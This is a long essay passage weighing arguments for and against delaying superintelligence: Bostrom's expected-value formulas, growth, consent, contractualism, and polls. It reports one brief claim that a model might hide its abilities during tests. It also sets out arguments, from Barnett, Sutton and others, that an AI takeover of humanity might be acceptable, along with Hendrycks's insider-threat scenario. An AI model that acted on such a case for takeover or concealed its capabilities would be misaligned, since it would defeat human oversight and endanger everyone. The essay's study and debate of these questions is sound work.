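If T is a billion years and the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is about 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years" without showing the working, saying only that galaxies last for billions of years. The precise answer is slightly higher even if T is exactly a billion years. If the risk falls from 20% to 19%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, and the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01/0.81 of a billion years, or 12.3 million years.

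By the same formula, with a billion years at stake, a one-year delay needs to lower the risk by only one in a billion to be worthwhile. The required reduction was 0.76 percentage points, more than seven million times as much, when the calculation covered only people now alive and included every death during the year.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians can simplify their theory to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" The maxim favors safety, which may or may not require delay. Utilitarians who follow it should support a pause that lowers existential risk, but they should oppose a badly designed pause that raises the risk by even one in a million.

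A longtermist, someone who gives priority to improving the long-run future, can still have a reason to hurry, because AI isn't the only danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. His other estimates, mostly for engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has foreseen, add up to about 9%, or 0.09 percentage points a year. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. Ord intended his numbers only as rough guesses, but with any similar guesses, the other dangers are a far stronger reason not to delay than the unused starlight.

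Bostrom also considered people who care only about those now alive. For them, he wrote, extinction would be a disaster comparable to poverty and disease, cutting about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He thought it unwarranted to assign less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive would survive to enjoy the settled universe. If some might survive that long, the interests of the living favor speed as well as safety. He examined this conflict in detail in his 2026 paper.

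According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss if humanity never spreads to the stars, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from spreading late. The two losses are reasons for opposite policies, so anyone who appeals to astronomical waste should make clear which one they mean.

### How long the future has to be

The ten-million-year figure depends on T, how long civilization will last, which nobody knows. The table shows how the longest worthwhile delay changes with T.

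| Expected length of the future | Delay lowers the risk by 0.1 points | Delay lowers the risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10,000 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 million years | 10 million years |

The top row isn't absurdly pessimistic. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that if humanity is in great danger now and remains so, it probably won't last long. With a 20% chance of extinction in every century, it would survive for about 500 years on average. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk this century would then be worth a delay of only five years, because something else would probably destroy humanity soon afterward.

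People who want a very long delay for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that the danger is temporary. They might think that humanity will be much safer once it has spread to many planets or learned to control superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040 would mean a wait of about 14 years. If 500 years are at stake, that wait would need to lower the risk by nearly three percentage points to be justified.

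### Growth as a duty to the future

The economist Tyler Cowen bases a case for speed on compound growth. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that people should care about distant generations nearly as much as about themselves, and should therefore try to make the economy grow as fast as it sustainably can. Over a century, an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 19 times as large, compared with seven times at 2%. Cowen calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point slower each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was that year.

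Cowen defends growth only if it is sustainable and respects human rights, so growth that ended in catastrophe would not qualify. But in 2023 he argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that people should "take the plunge". He has also suggested in interviews that civilization may have only several centuries left. If so, extra growth in this century matters a good deal, and safety justifies only a few years of delay.

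If civilization could last for millions of years, the argument from growth is weaker. An economy can't grow by 3% a year forever, because the matter and energy within reach are limited. Once economies approach that limit, a country that grew quickly is no richer than one that grew slowly. Faster growth only changes when a country gets there, so the small fraction d/T applies again.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks when speeding up progress does lasting good. He considers what would change if everything humanity will ever achieve happened a year sooner. If some outside event ends humanity on a fixed date, people trade a year at today's level for an extra year at the height of their civilization. But if humanity ends because of something it invents, that invention also arrives a year sooner, so people lose a year and gain nothing. Ord thinks we know too little about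 how humanity will end to say that faster progress in general is good. He suggests trying to change which kinds of progress come first. Moving researchers from making AI more powerful to making it safer would do this.

Growth would matter much more if it made extinction less likely. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue that it usually does. One reason is that faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose people can make a deadly virus but can't yet stop one, which creates a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is 9.5% if they take 100 years to develop a defense, but 4.9% if faster growth cuts that to 50 years.

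The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's model. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that under good policies, the yearly risk first rises as technology advances and then falls, and that growth brings the safer period closer.

This is a good argument about dangers that last as long as people stay at a certain stage, but it works less well for dangers that come from taking a step. If launching superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever it happens, doubling the speed of progress doesn't reduce that risk, and raises it if there is less time for safety research. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that rapid change can be dangerous, but think this danger must be extreme, or policy very bad, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Many people who fear superintelligence believe both conditions hold. Companies racing one another may spend less on safety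 than the public would like, however rich the public gets.

### If AI replaced humanity and carried on

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that an AI that killed everyone would end everything valuable. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, disagrees. He argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the universe empty, but an AI that took over might build a civilization across many galaxies, and the minds in it might live well.

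Bostrom's own definition allows for this possibility. In 2003 he described an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. Because he wrote "Earth-originating" rather than "human," the definition could include an AI that people built.

Barnett addresses his argument to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks that many of them present the case for delay as impartial when it rests on speciesism, a preference for one's own species for its own sake. He compares an AI takeover to each human generation dying and making room for the next. He still calls human extinction a moral disaster for the people who would die, but he argues that if this is the objection, the interests of people now alive should decide the matter. By his estimate, a ten-year pause that cut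 the risk from 2% to 1% would result in the loss of 680 million lives, or 8.3% of the world's population, assuming that AI would have saved everyone who died in those years.

We can test his objection by adding one quantity to the formula. Let v be the value of the future after an AI takeover, as a fraction of the value of the future after a safe launch. Preventing a takeover then gains only the difference between the two, so the longest worthwhile delay becomes

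d = r × (1 − v) × T

With a billion years and one percentage point, a v of 0.5 shortens the longest justified delay from ten million years to five million, and a v of 0.99 shortens it to 100,000. For a one-year delay to be a mistake, v would have to be above 0.9999999. Barnett therefore has to show that the expected value of an AI civilization is about as great as that of the future people would otherwise have, not just that such a civilization might have value.

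That is possible. If v has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 10, its expected value is 1. Computer minds might be far happier than people or need far fewer resources, which could make v very large. But people who kept control of AI could create such minds too. For v to be above 1, AIs that took over against their makers' wishes would have to use the universe better than people could with help from AIs they trusted.

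A v of 0 would also be hard to justify. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future, either because they are conscious or because they can plan and reason about their own goals robustly enough. They warn that people could do grave harm by neglecting AIs that matter or by making sacrifices for AIs that don't, so simply being cautious doesn't settle how to treat them. AIs that matter morally might also lead bad lives, in which case v could be negative.

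### Whether ignorance favors either side

Barnett says that nobody has good evidence about whether v is high or low, so there is no more reason to delay AI by default than to speed it up. If AIs would produce more well-being than people, delaying them to protect human control would be an enormous mistake.

Several readers of his argument denied that we are equally ignorant of the values of future humans and AIs. The next human generation will share our genes and much of our culture, so its values will probably resemble ours, while an AI's values could be almost anything. Barnett answered that AIs won't have arbitrary values, since people choose how to train them and train them on human writing. This is a reasonable answer, but a takeover would also be evidence about the AI responsible. An AI that kills or overpowers its makers seems less likely than most to care about the welfare of others.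 Nate Soares thinks there would probably be little or no conscious experience after a takeover, which would make v close to 0.

Even perfectly symmetrical ignorance could favor waiting. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1, and v, the value of a future after an AI takeover, is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The expected value of v is 1, so preventing a takeover seems to gain nothing. But people who waited until they knew v could keep control if it was 0 and hand it over if it was 2. Their future would be worth 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, or 1.5 on average. This is an example of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay if a takeover would be permanent and a delay would not.

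This reply's weak point is its assumption that people would act on what they learned. Barnett worries that delay would entrench human control. If people would refuse to hand over power whatever they discovered, waiting wouldn't preserve the option of handing it over. But it would still give them time to learn how to create AIs that live well, which wouldn't require people to give up any power.

Other critics set aside how valuable AIs are and argue that nearly everyone alive wants humanity to continue, while AIs that don't exist yet want nothing. Barnett doubts that people want this strongly, because they save very little for distant generations. But one person's savings would do almost nothing to prevent human extinction, so people could care a great deal and still not save.

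Barnett also asks which of two futures people would choose. In one, everyone now alive enjoys another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new human beings replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but that future also gives them 98 more years of life and spares them the suffering. A fairer test would give people equally long and happy lives in both futures and vary only who comes afterward.

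### Whether utilitarians are a danger

Some people in the AI industry say that AI should succeed humanity. Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligence "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, has said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry are building AI partly because they want it to succeed humanity, as well as for money and because they believe someone else will build it if they don't.

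In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, distinguishes people who favor AI because it is fitter to survive from utilitarians, who might favor it because it could be happier. He thinks the utilitarians are more dangerous, though their motives are gentler. He agrees with Barnett that an impartial utilitarian has no special reason to prefer human beings, but concludes that people shouldn't let utilitarians shape AI.

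Hendrycks worries that if the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge, some employees of an AI company could release systems that can take control. They would do this because they believe the limits will deprive the universe of vast numbers of happy AIs. They wouldn't want anyone to die, but they would accept some risk of extinction for the sake of a better future. Hendrycks calls this an "insider threat" and thinks the government may need to block such employees' influence once AI can do more of the research.

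As part of his evidence, Hendrycks cites the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely to answer moral questions correctly. He also cites Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI think tank Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with one person ruling the world, not with democracy. Finally, he cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates, though not from a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter.

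Hendrycks's remaining evidence is that several senior people at Anthropic have lived with or married leaders of the effective altruism movement, and that effective altruists hold important positions in AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This shows that the movement has influence, but not that any of these people would release a dangerous AI. Hendrycks himself says that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for slower AI development, which one wouldn't expect from someone willing to risk humanity's future to create happy machines.

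Members of the movement discussed the charge in an Effective Altruism Forum thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One wrote that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian could easily want people to stay in control, since AIs might be incapable of well-being or might mostly suffer. Another pointed out that anyone who wants to fill the universe with happy AIs still has to learn how to control what AIs aim for, since an AI with arbitrary goals won't pursue anyone's happiness, including its own. On this view, even a utilitarian who would welcome AI successors has reason to go slowly.

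A utilitarian could also preserve humanity while giving up very little. If people and their machines could settle ten million galaxies, leaving one to human beings would sacrifice a ten-millionth of the total. Hendrycks considers such a compromise and replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that a choice might arise between guaranteeing human survival and pursuing the greatest possible happiness. Under the formula, some risk of extinction would then be worth taking if v is high enough. His charge is therefore a fair criticism of the theory, though he hasn't shown that the people he names would act on it.

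Hendrycks proposes an alternative to impartiality called Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Someone who followed it could be kind to AIs without letting them replace humanity. But a critic says in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* that a table in the Eigenism paper gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Another reader objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. Most people care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers count for almost nothing, and neither impartiality nor Eigenism captures that very well.

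### More lives, more suffering

Bostrom assumed that the lives lost to delay would have been worth living. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) explores what follows if some would not have been. It defines a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

Even if only a small share of future lives went badly, the number of people suffering could be very large. If one in a thousand people in a settled supercluster lived in misery, the ten trillion lives that Bostrom says each second of delay loses would include ten billion miserable ones, more than the number of people alive today.

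Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome, which people with different values will judge differently:

- A small share of a huge population suffers terribly, and their suffering exceeds everything in Earth's history.
- At some point in time, more people have mainly unhappy lives than mainly happy ones.
- Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history.

Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would try to avoid the first two but might accept them if doing so allowed even more happiness. They would always reject the third. Others think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that creating happy people isn't especially important while preventing misery is. For them, the first outcome alone could make a rich, crowded universe worse than an empty one. To support the idea that some fates are worse than death, Sotala and Gloor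 cite a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying.

The risk of suffering can strengthen the case for safety. If the future after an AI takeover would be as bad as the future after a safe launch would be good, then v is −1, and preventing the takeover is worth twice as much as preventing extinction. But people might also cause vast suffering while in control, for instance by running programs that nobody realizes are conscious. Someone who expects more misery than happiness even after a safe launch has no reason to regret delay, and can't treat survival as the main goal.

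Sotala and Gloor don't recommend delay as a general remedy, because superintelligence could also prevent or end great suffering. They suggest looking for measures that reduce either the risk of suffering or the risk of extinction without raising the other, so that people with different values can work together. Research into whether AI systems can suffer might be one such measure, and a pause would give researchers more time for it.

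### Tiny chances and unforeseeable effects

The formula r × T gives its strangest results when r is tiny. Suppose that a one-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With a billion years at stake, this would be worth a delay of 1,000 years, so by this formula the one-year pause is easily justified. Among people now alive, though, the pause would save about 8,200 lives in expectation, and millions might die because of it. Many people think that reasoning is mistaken if it lets such a small chance of a vast future outweigh so many deaths.

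The journalist Dylan Matthews made a related complaint about efforts to reduce existential risk. He argued that if the future is large enough, it matters whether their chance of success is around one in 10^15 or one in 10^50, and nobody can tell which it is. The forum post *A response to Matthews on AI risk* replies that he gave no reason to think the chance of useful safety research is even as low as one in a hundred. This is a good reply for governments and large companies, whose decisions might change the risk by whole percentage points. It helps less if someone defends a policy with large downsides by saying that even the slightest reduction in risk would justify it.

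Ignoring tiny chances also causes problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible, since it multiplies the reward by ten and its probability by 0.999. After 14,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in a million of living any longer. To avoid this result, the person must at some point refuse a reward ten times as great because of a very slight extra risk, or deny that if a second ticket is better than the first and a third is better than the second, then the third is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has a disturbing implication here, so the strange advice alone doesn't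 prove that r × T is wrong.

Long-run effects are also hard to foresee. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. The bandit's mercy led to the Holocaust, though no one could have blamed him for it. If an act has effects for thousands of years, the person who does it may be unable to know most of what makes it good or bad.

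Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, thinks this is often harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to a tyrant's birth, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the unknown effects cancel out when we decide what to do. The decision is harder when there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, as with a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety researchers time they need, let a less careful country take the lead, or leave people exposed for longer to other dangers.

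The formula makes this problem worse. If lowering the risk by one in a billion justifies a year's delay, then an overlooked effect that raises it by one in a billion cancels the benefit. A longtermist can reply that extinction is easier to reason about than most distant events, since it would end human history whatever else happened. They can add that if a policy is expected to lower the risk by a whole percentage point, its effect doesn't need to be estimated to the nearest billionth. That reply is convincing if there is good evidence that the policy would lower the risk. If there are equally good reasons to think it would raise the risk, multiplying by a billion years raises the stakes but doesn't help determine whether to adopt the policy.

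## Whether anyone may impose the risk without consent

Some critics of the AI companies object to the race for superintelligence because it gambles with other people's lives without their consent. This objection applies even if building superintelligence soon is a good bet, whether for people alive now or for the far future. Few people would let a stranger gamble with their savings without asking, even at favorable odds.

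### The taxi at the opening bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. For someone with 40 years left, the jump would shorten expected life by nearly five months.

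Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has an even stronger obligation to hold back, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a new AI model, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers.

The example is a little unfair to accelerationists, because they hope to gain much more than five minutes. Suppose a fourth passenger is having a heart attack and has a 20% chance of dying if the taxi waits for the bridge. The others might then have a duty to accept the 1% risk, but the driver should still ask them.

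OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the risk was worth taking, since the taxi would probably have landed safely too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) makes a similar point with a heavy truck and a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under it. If acts were right whenever they turned out well, sending the truck across would have been right if the bridge happened to hold.

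Scientists have taken such a risk before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the danger and found ignition very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as physicists now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

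### The Faust parameter

No activity is perfectly safe, so a ban on imposing any risk at all would forbid people to cross the street. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, suggested a way to discuss how much risk is too much. His 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

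Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that this was not his estimate of the danger, as some readers had thought. He then estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström uses the term for the highest extinction risk at which someone would let AI development continue. He doesn't give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be more than 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

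A Faust parameter is the highest risk that one person would accept. If Aaronson would accept 2% and his neighbor only 0.01%, they can't each set their own limit, because a launch exposes both of them to the same danger. Setting the limit at the median would expose half the population to more risk than they would accept.

The limit also has to cover the combined risk of all releases. If each new model carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving is 82% after 10 releases and 49% after 35. Several companies are releasing models, so 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

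This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. They might instead come from a single flaw in the way companies train AI. If there is a 2% chance that such a flaw exists and will cause a disaster, the total risk stays at 2% however many models they release. A harmless release is also some evidence that a slightly more capable model will be harmless. But the risk per release could rise as models become more powerful.

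### Why medical consent is a poor fit

The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save the patient's life. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, but by the medical standard of consent, one person's refusal would be enough to stop the launch.

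The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the medical rule of informed consent can't be extended to projects that affect whole populations. If everyone had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. Without one, some people would have no way to opt out, so he thinks it would be wrong to speak of informed consent. Requiring unanimous consent would also let anyone block everyday activities, creating what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a society of stalemates". Every driver slightly endangers the neighbors, so any resident of a town could forbid all the others to drive.

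Hansson also objects that asking for consent lets people accept or reject a finished proposal but gives them no part in drawing it up. A referendum on one company's superintelligence might leave out an option many voters would prefer, such as specialized medical AI.

It would also be hard to inform people properly. Häggström argues that developers can't test a model in every situation it will encounter, and that a clever model might hide its abilities during tests. Anyone asking the public for consent therefore couldn't say how likely a disaster is. People could still consent, as patients sometimes do to experimental treatments with unknown risks, but those patients have to be told that the risks are unknown.

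Hansson's own proposal starts from a pro tanto right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right has to give way quite often, and it is hard to say when. Nozick doubted that any minimum probability could settle this, because stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Hansson suggests that people may exchange risks. For example, one person may endanger another by driving if the other may do the same, as long as the whole system is fair and benefits everyone exposed.

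AI developers don't obviously meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi can't expose Altman to any comparable danger, and she gains from his work only if its benefits reach her. A company that promised to share its cures worldwide would have a better case. But such exchanges work because small risks even out over many people and many years, which couldn't happen after an extinction.

### What would count as a democratic mandate

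Häggström wants companies to have collective consent before they impose the risk. That consent would come through elections in which AI risk is at the center of the campaign and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asked for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

The second standard is far harder to meet. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would fall far short of it. Nobody can hold a worldwide election, and billions of people live under governments that don't hold free elections.

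Winning an election does not show that voters consented to the risk. Donald Trump won in 2024 and opposes slowing down AI, but AI was not a leading issue in that campaign. An accelerationist can reply that people elect representatives to decide whatever comes up, and that governments built nuclear weapons without a referendum. This is a fair defense of government decisions, but it is weaker for decisions by companies, because their leaders, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, are not elected by the public.

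Voters must also be able to refuse the pursuit of human-level AI. The political theorist Elke Schwarz complained in 2023 that power over AI was already too concentrated for the public even to suggest collectively that companies should not pursue this goal, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

A majority also binds people who voted the other way. If 60% of the world agreed to a launch, about 3.3 billion people would not have. Losing a vote is usually tolerable because the losers can try again at the next election, but there would be no next election after a launch that went wrong. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions. Roughly three in ten people are under 18, so someone would also have to decide for them, even though they have the most years to lose.

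Aaronson rejects the demand for permission. He asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power and cars, and what right anyone has to take AI away now from people who want it. This is a problem for Häggström's argument that AI needs democratic consent even if it causes no catastrophe, because it will transform work and society. Electricity did that too, and few people think it needed a vote. The comparison is much weaker for extinction risk. Printers did not believe that their presses might kill everyone, whereas Amodei, as Häggström notes, put the risk from AI at 10 to 25% in 2023.

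### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls have come closer than any election to asking people directly, though the ones described here cover only Americans. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's detailed analysis of the survey (2025).

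The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in these results. But other pollsters have found similar majorities:

- In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reports that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.
- In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 25% opposed it. Its supporters included 63% of Republicans.
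- In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll asked about the speed of AI development. The answers were "too fast" (64%), "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause still had to support or oppose the whole package. In a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News on September 16–18, 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). These preferences may be hard to satisfy together, since the country could lose its lead if it slowed down.

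People may also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The AP-NORC poll found that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Bostrom's models would predict that, because the young have more years to lose in an early launch, but young people are also looking for their first jobs, which could explain their concern too.

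These results are good evidence that companies lack the American public's consent to race toward superintelligence, but they don't show what risk people would accept. The reported questions did not ask people to weigh a chance of extinction against a chance of curing their own disease, and saying that AI must be safe first doesn't specify how safe. Poll answers also aren't binding. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens who heard evidence from both sides, and knew that their government would act on their decision, would come much closer to giving consent.

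### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists ask whether a decision could be justified to each person separately, not how many people support it in a poll or election. According to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that many small complaints therefore cannot be added up to outweigh a large one. On this view, if we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache, we must save Ann, however many other people there are.

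Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when someone faces only a risk of harm. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) approached the problem through an example, described by Rüger, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves all of them but leaves each child with one paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none.

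In his original theory, Scanlon judged complaints by how things turn out. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg, so on this view doctors should use the first. Frick judges complaints beforehand, by each child's prospects. Each child's prospects are better with the second vaccine, so doctors who choose it can tell each of them, "we did what was in your own best interest". Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind, partly because of Frick's work.

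Suppose an AI system would give 20 more years to a sick woman who has two left, and five more to a healthy young man who has 60, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Launching it raises her expected remaining life from 2 years to 19.8 (0.9 × 22) and lowers his from 60 to 58.5 (0.9 × 65). Her complaint against holding the system back is therefore 17.8 years, and his complaint against launching it is 1.5. On Frick's approach, developers should launch it even if there were a thousand young men for every sick woman, because the men can't add their complaints together. His complaint is stronger than hers only if the risk exceeds about 29%.

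This is a powerful argument for speed, and it doesn't depend on adding up benefits and harms across people. A contractualist could resist it by giving more weight to a complaint about being killed than to one about not being cured, on the grounds that doing harm is worse than allowing it. At a 10% risk, the man's complaint would need about twelve times its ordinary weight to match hers.

Scanlon's original approach is harder to apply to the AI launch, which has a 90% chance of killing nobody. Among a million vaccinated children, some will almost certainly die and so have a complaint. If we still count the complaint people would have in the worst case, without discounting it for being unlikely, the man's loss of 60 years would outweigh the woman's loss of 20, and the launch would be wrong even at a risk of one in a billion. By the same reasoning, airlines would have to stop flying, because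 a person on the ground killed by a falling plane loses far more than passengers would lose by taking the train.

Rüger argues that Frick's approach also goes wrong. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and one box has weaker glass. You must let him either shoot into the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will crack and leave each hostage with a minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, Frick and Scanlon agree that you must save her. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box, so Frick would have to allow that shot. Rüger finds no reason why making the boxes opaque should make it acceptable to let someone die.

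His objection matters most for dangers that would harm some people and spare others, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI. Developers could not excuse imposing such a risk by saying that nobody knew in advance who the victims would be. The objection matters less for extinction, in which everyone would be a victim.

### When to guard against the worst outcome

Another way to choose is the maximin rule, which takes the option whose worst result is least bad. Rawls thought people who did not know their place in society would follow it if they also had no idea of their odds of ending up in any particular position. The economist John Harsanyi assumed instead that they would have an equal chance of being anyone. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, for example, each person would assume a 20% chance of becoming one. He concluded that they would choose the option with the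 highest expected value.

Maximin would be absurd as a general rule, since the worst result of leaving the house is death. Rawls recommended it only in special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited form of precaution, and added a requirement that the feared outcome be realistic. The rule is reasonable if:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
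- people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- those results are realistic possibilities.

AI fits the first condition fairly well. Aaronson's 2% and Amodei's 10 to 25% are personal judgments, and there is no record of past launches to check them against. The third condition plainly holds if extinction is possible. There is more disagreement about whether extinction is realistic, but people who build the technology take it seriously. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low.

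The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2035, but a patient with a year to live cares about almost nothing else. Waiting also doesn't guarantee anyone a tolerable minimum if a pandemic or a less careful developer could cause a disaster in the meantime. The case for maximin is therefore stronger for a short pause, after which most people could still enjoy the benefits, than for a permanent ban.

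The precautionary principle in law is more modest than maximin. As defined in the 1992 Rio Declaration and European Union law, it says that governments may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but have not proved. The principle concerns how much evidence a government needs before acting. A government could follow it by requiring safety tests, without banning anything.

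### Whether waiting imposes a risk too

A defender of speed can make the same objection to delay. A government that holds back AI may make old and sick people more likely to die, and most of them never agreed to that either. If a launch needs everyone's consent, perhaps a delay does too. But then a government would have no permissible policy if one person objected to launching and another objected to waiting. Any workable rule therefore has to treat either launching or waiting as the default.

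Supporters of delay can argue that waiting is the default, because people are normally entitled to refuse to join someone else's gamble but not to force others into one for their own benefit. A dying woman may take an experimental drug because only she is at risk. If the drug also had a one-in-ten chance of poisoning her whole town, her consent would not be enough. A superintelligence resembles a drug that could poison the town, because nobody can limit its dangers to volunteers.

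Nobody can opt out of either a pause or a launch. A pause also concentrates its harms on people who are already badly off, such as the seriously ill, and some would find that unfair. Suppose we must either leave one sick person with a 90% chance of dying or expose each of 100 others to a 1% chance. Leaving the sick person at risk leads to slightly fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1), but spreading the danger can seem fairer. With superintelligence, however, the 1% would be the chance that all 100 die together, along with the sick person.

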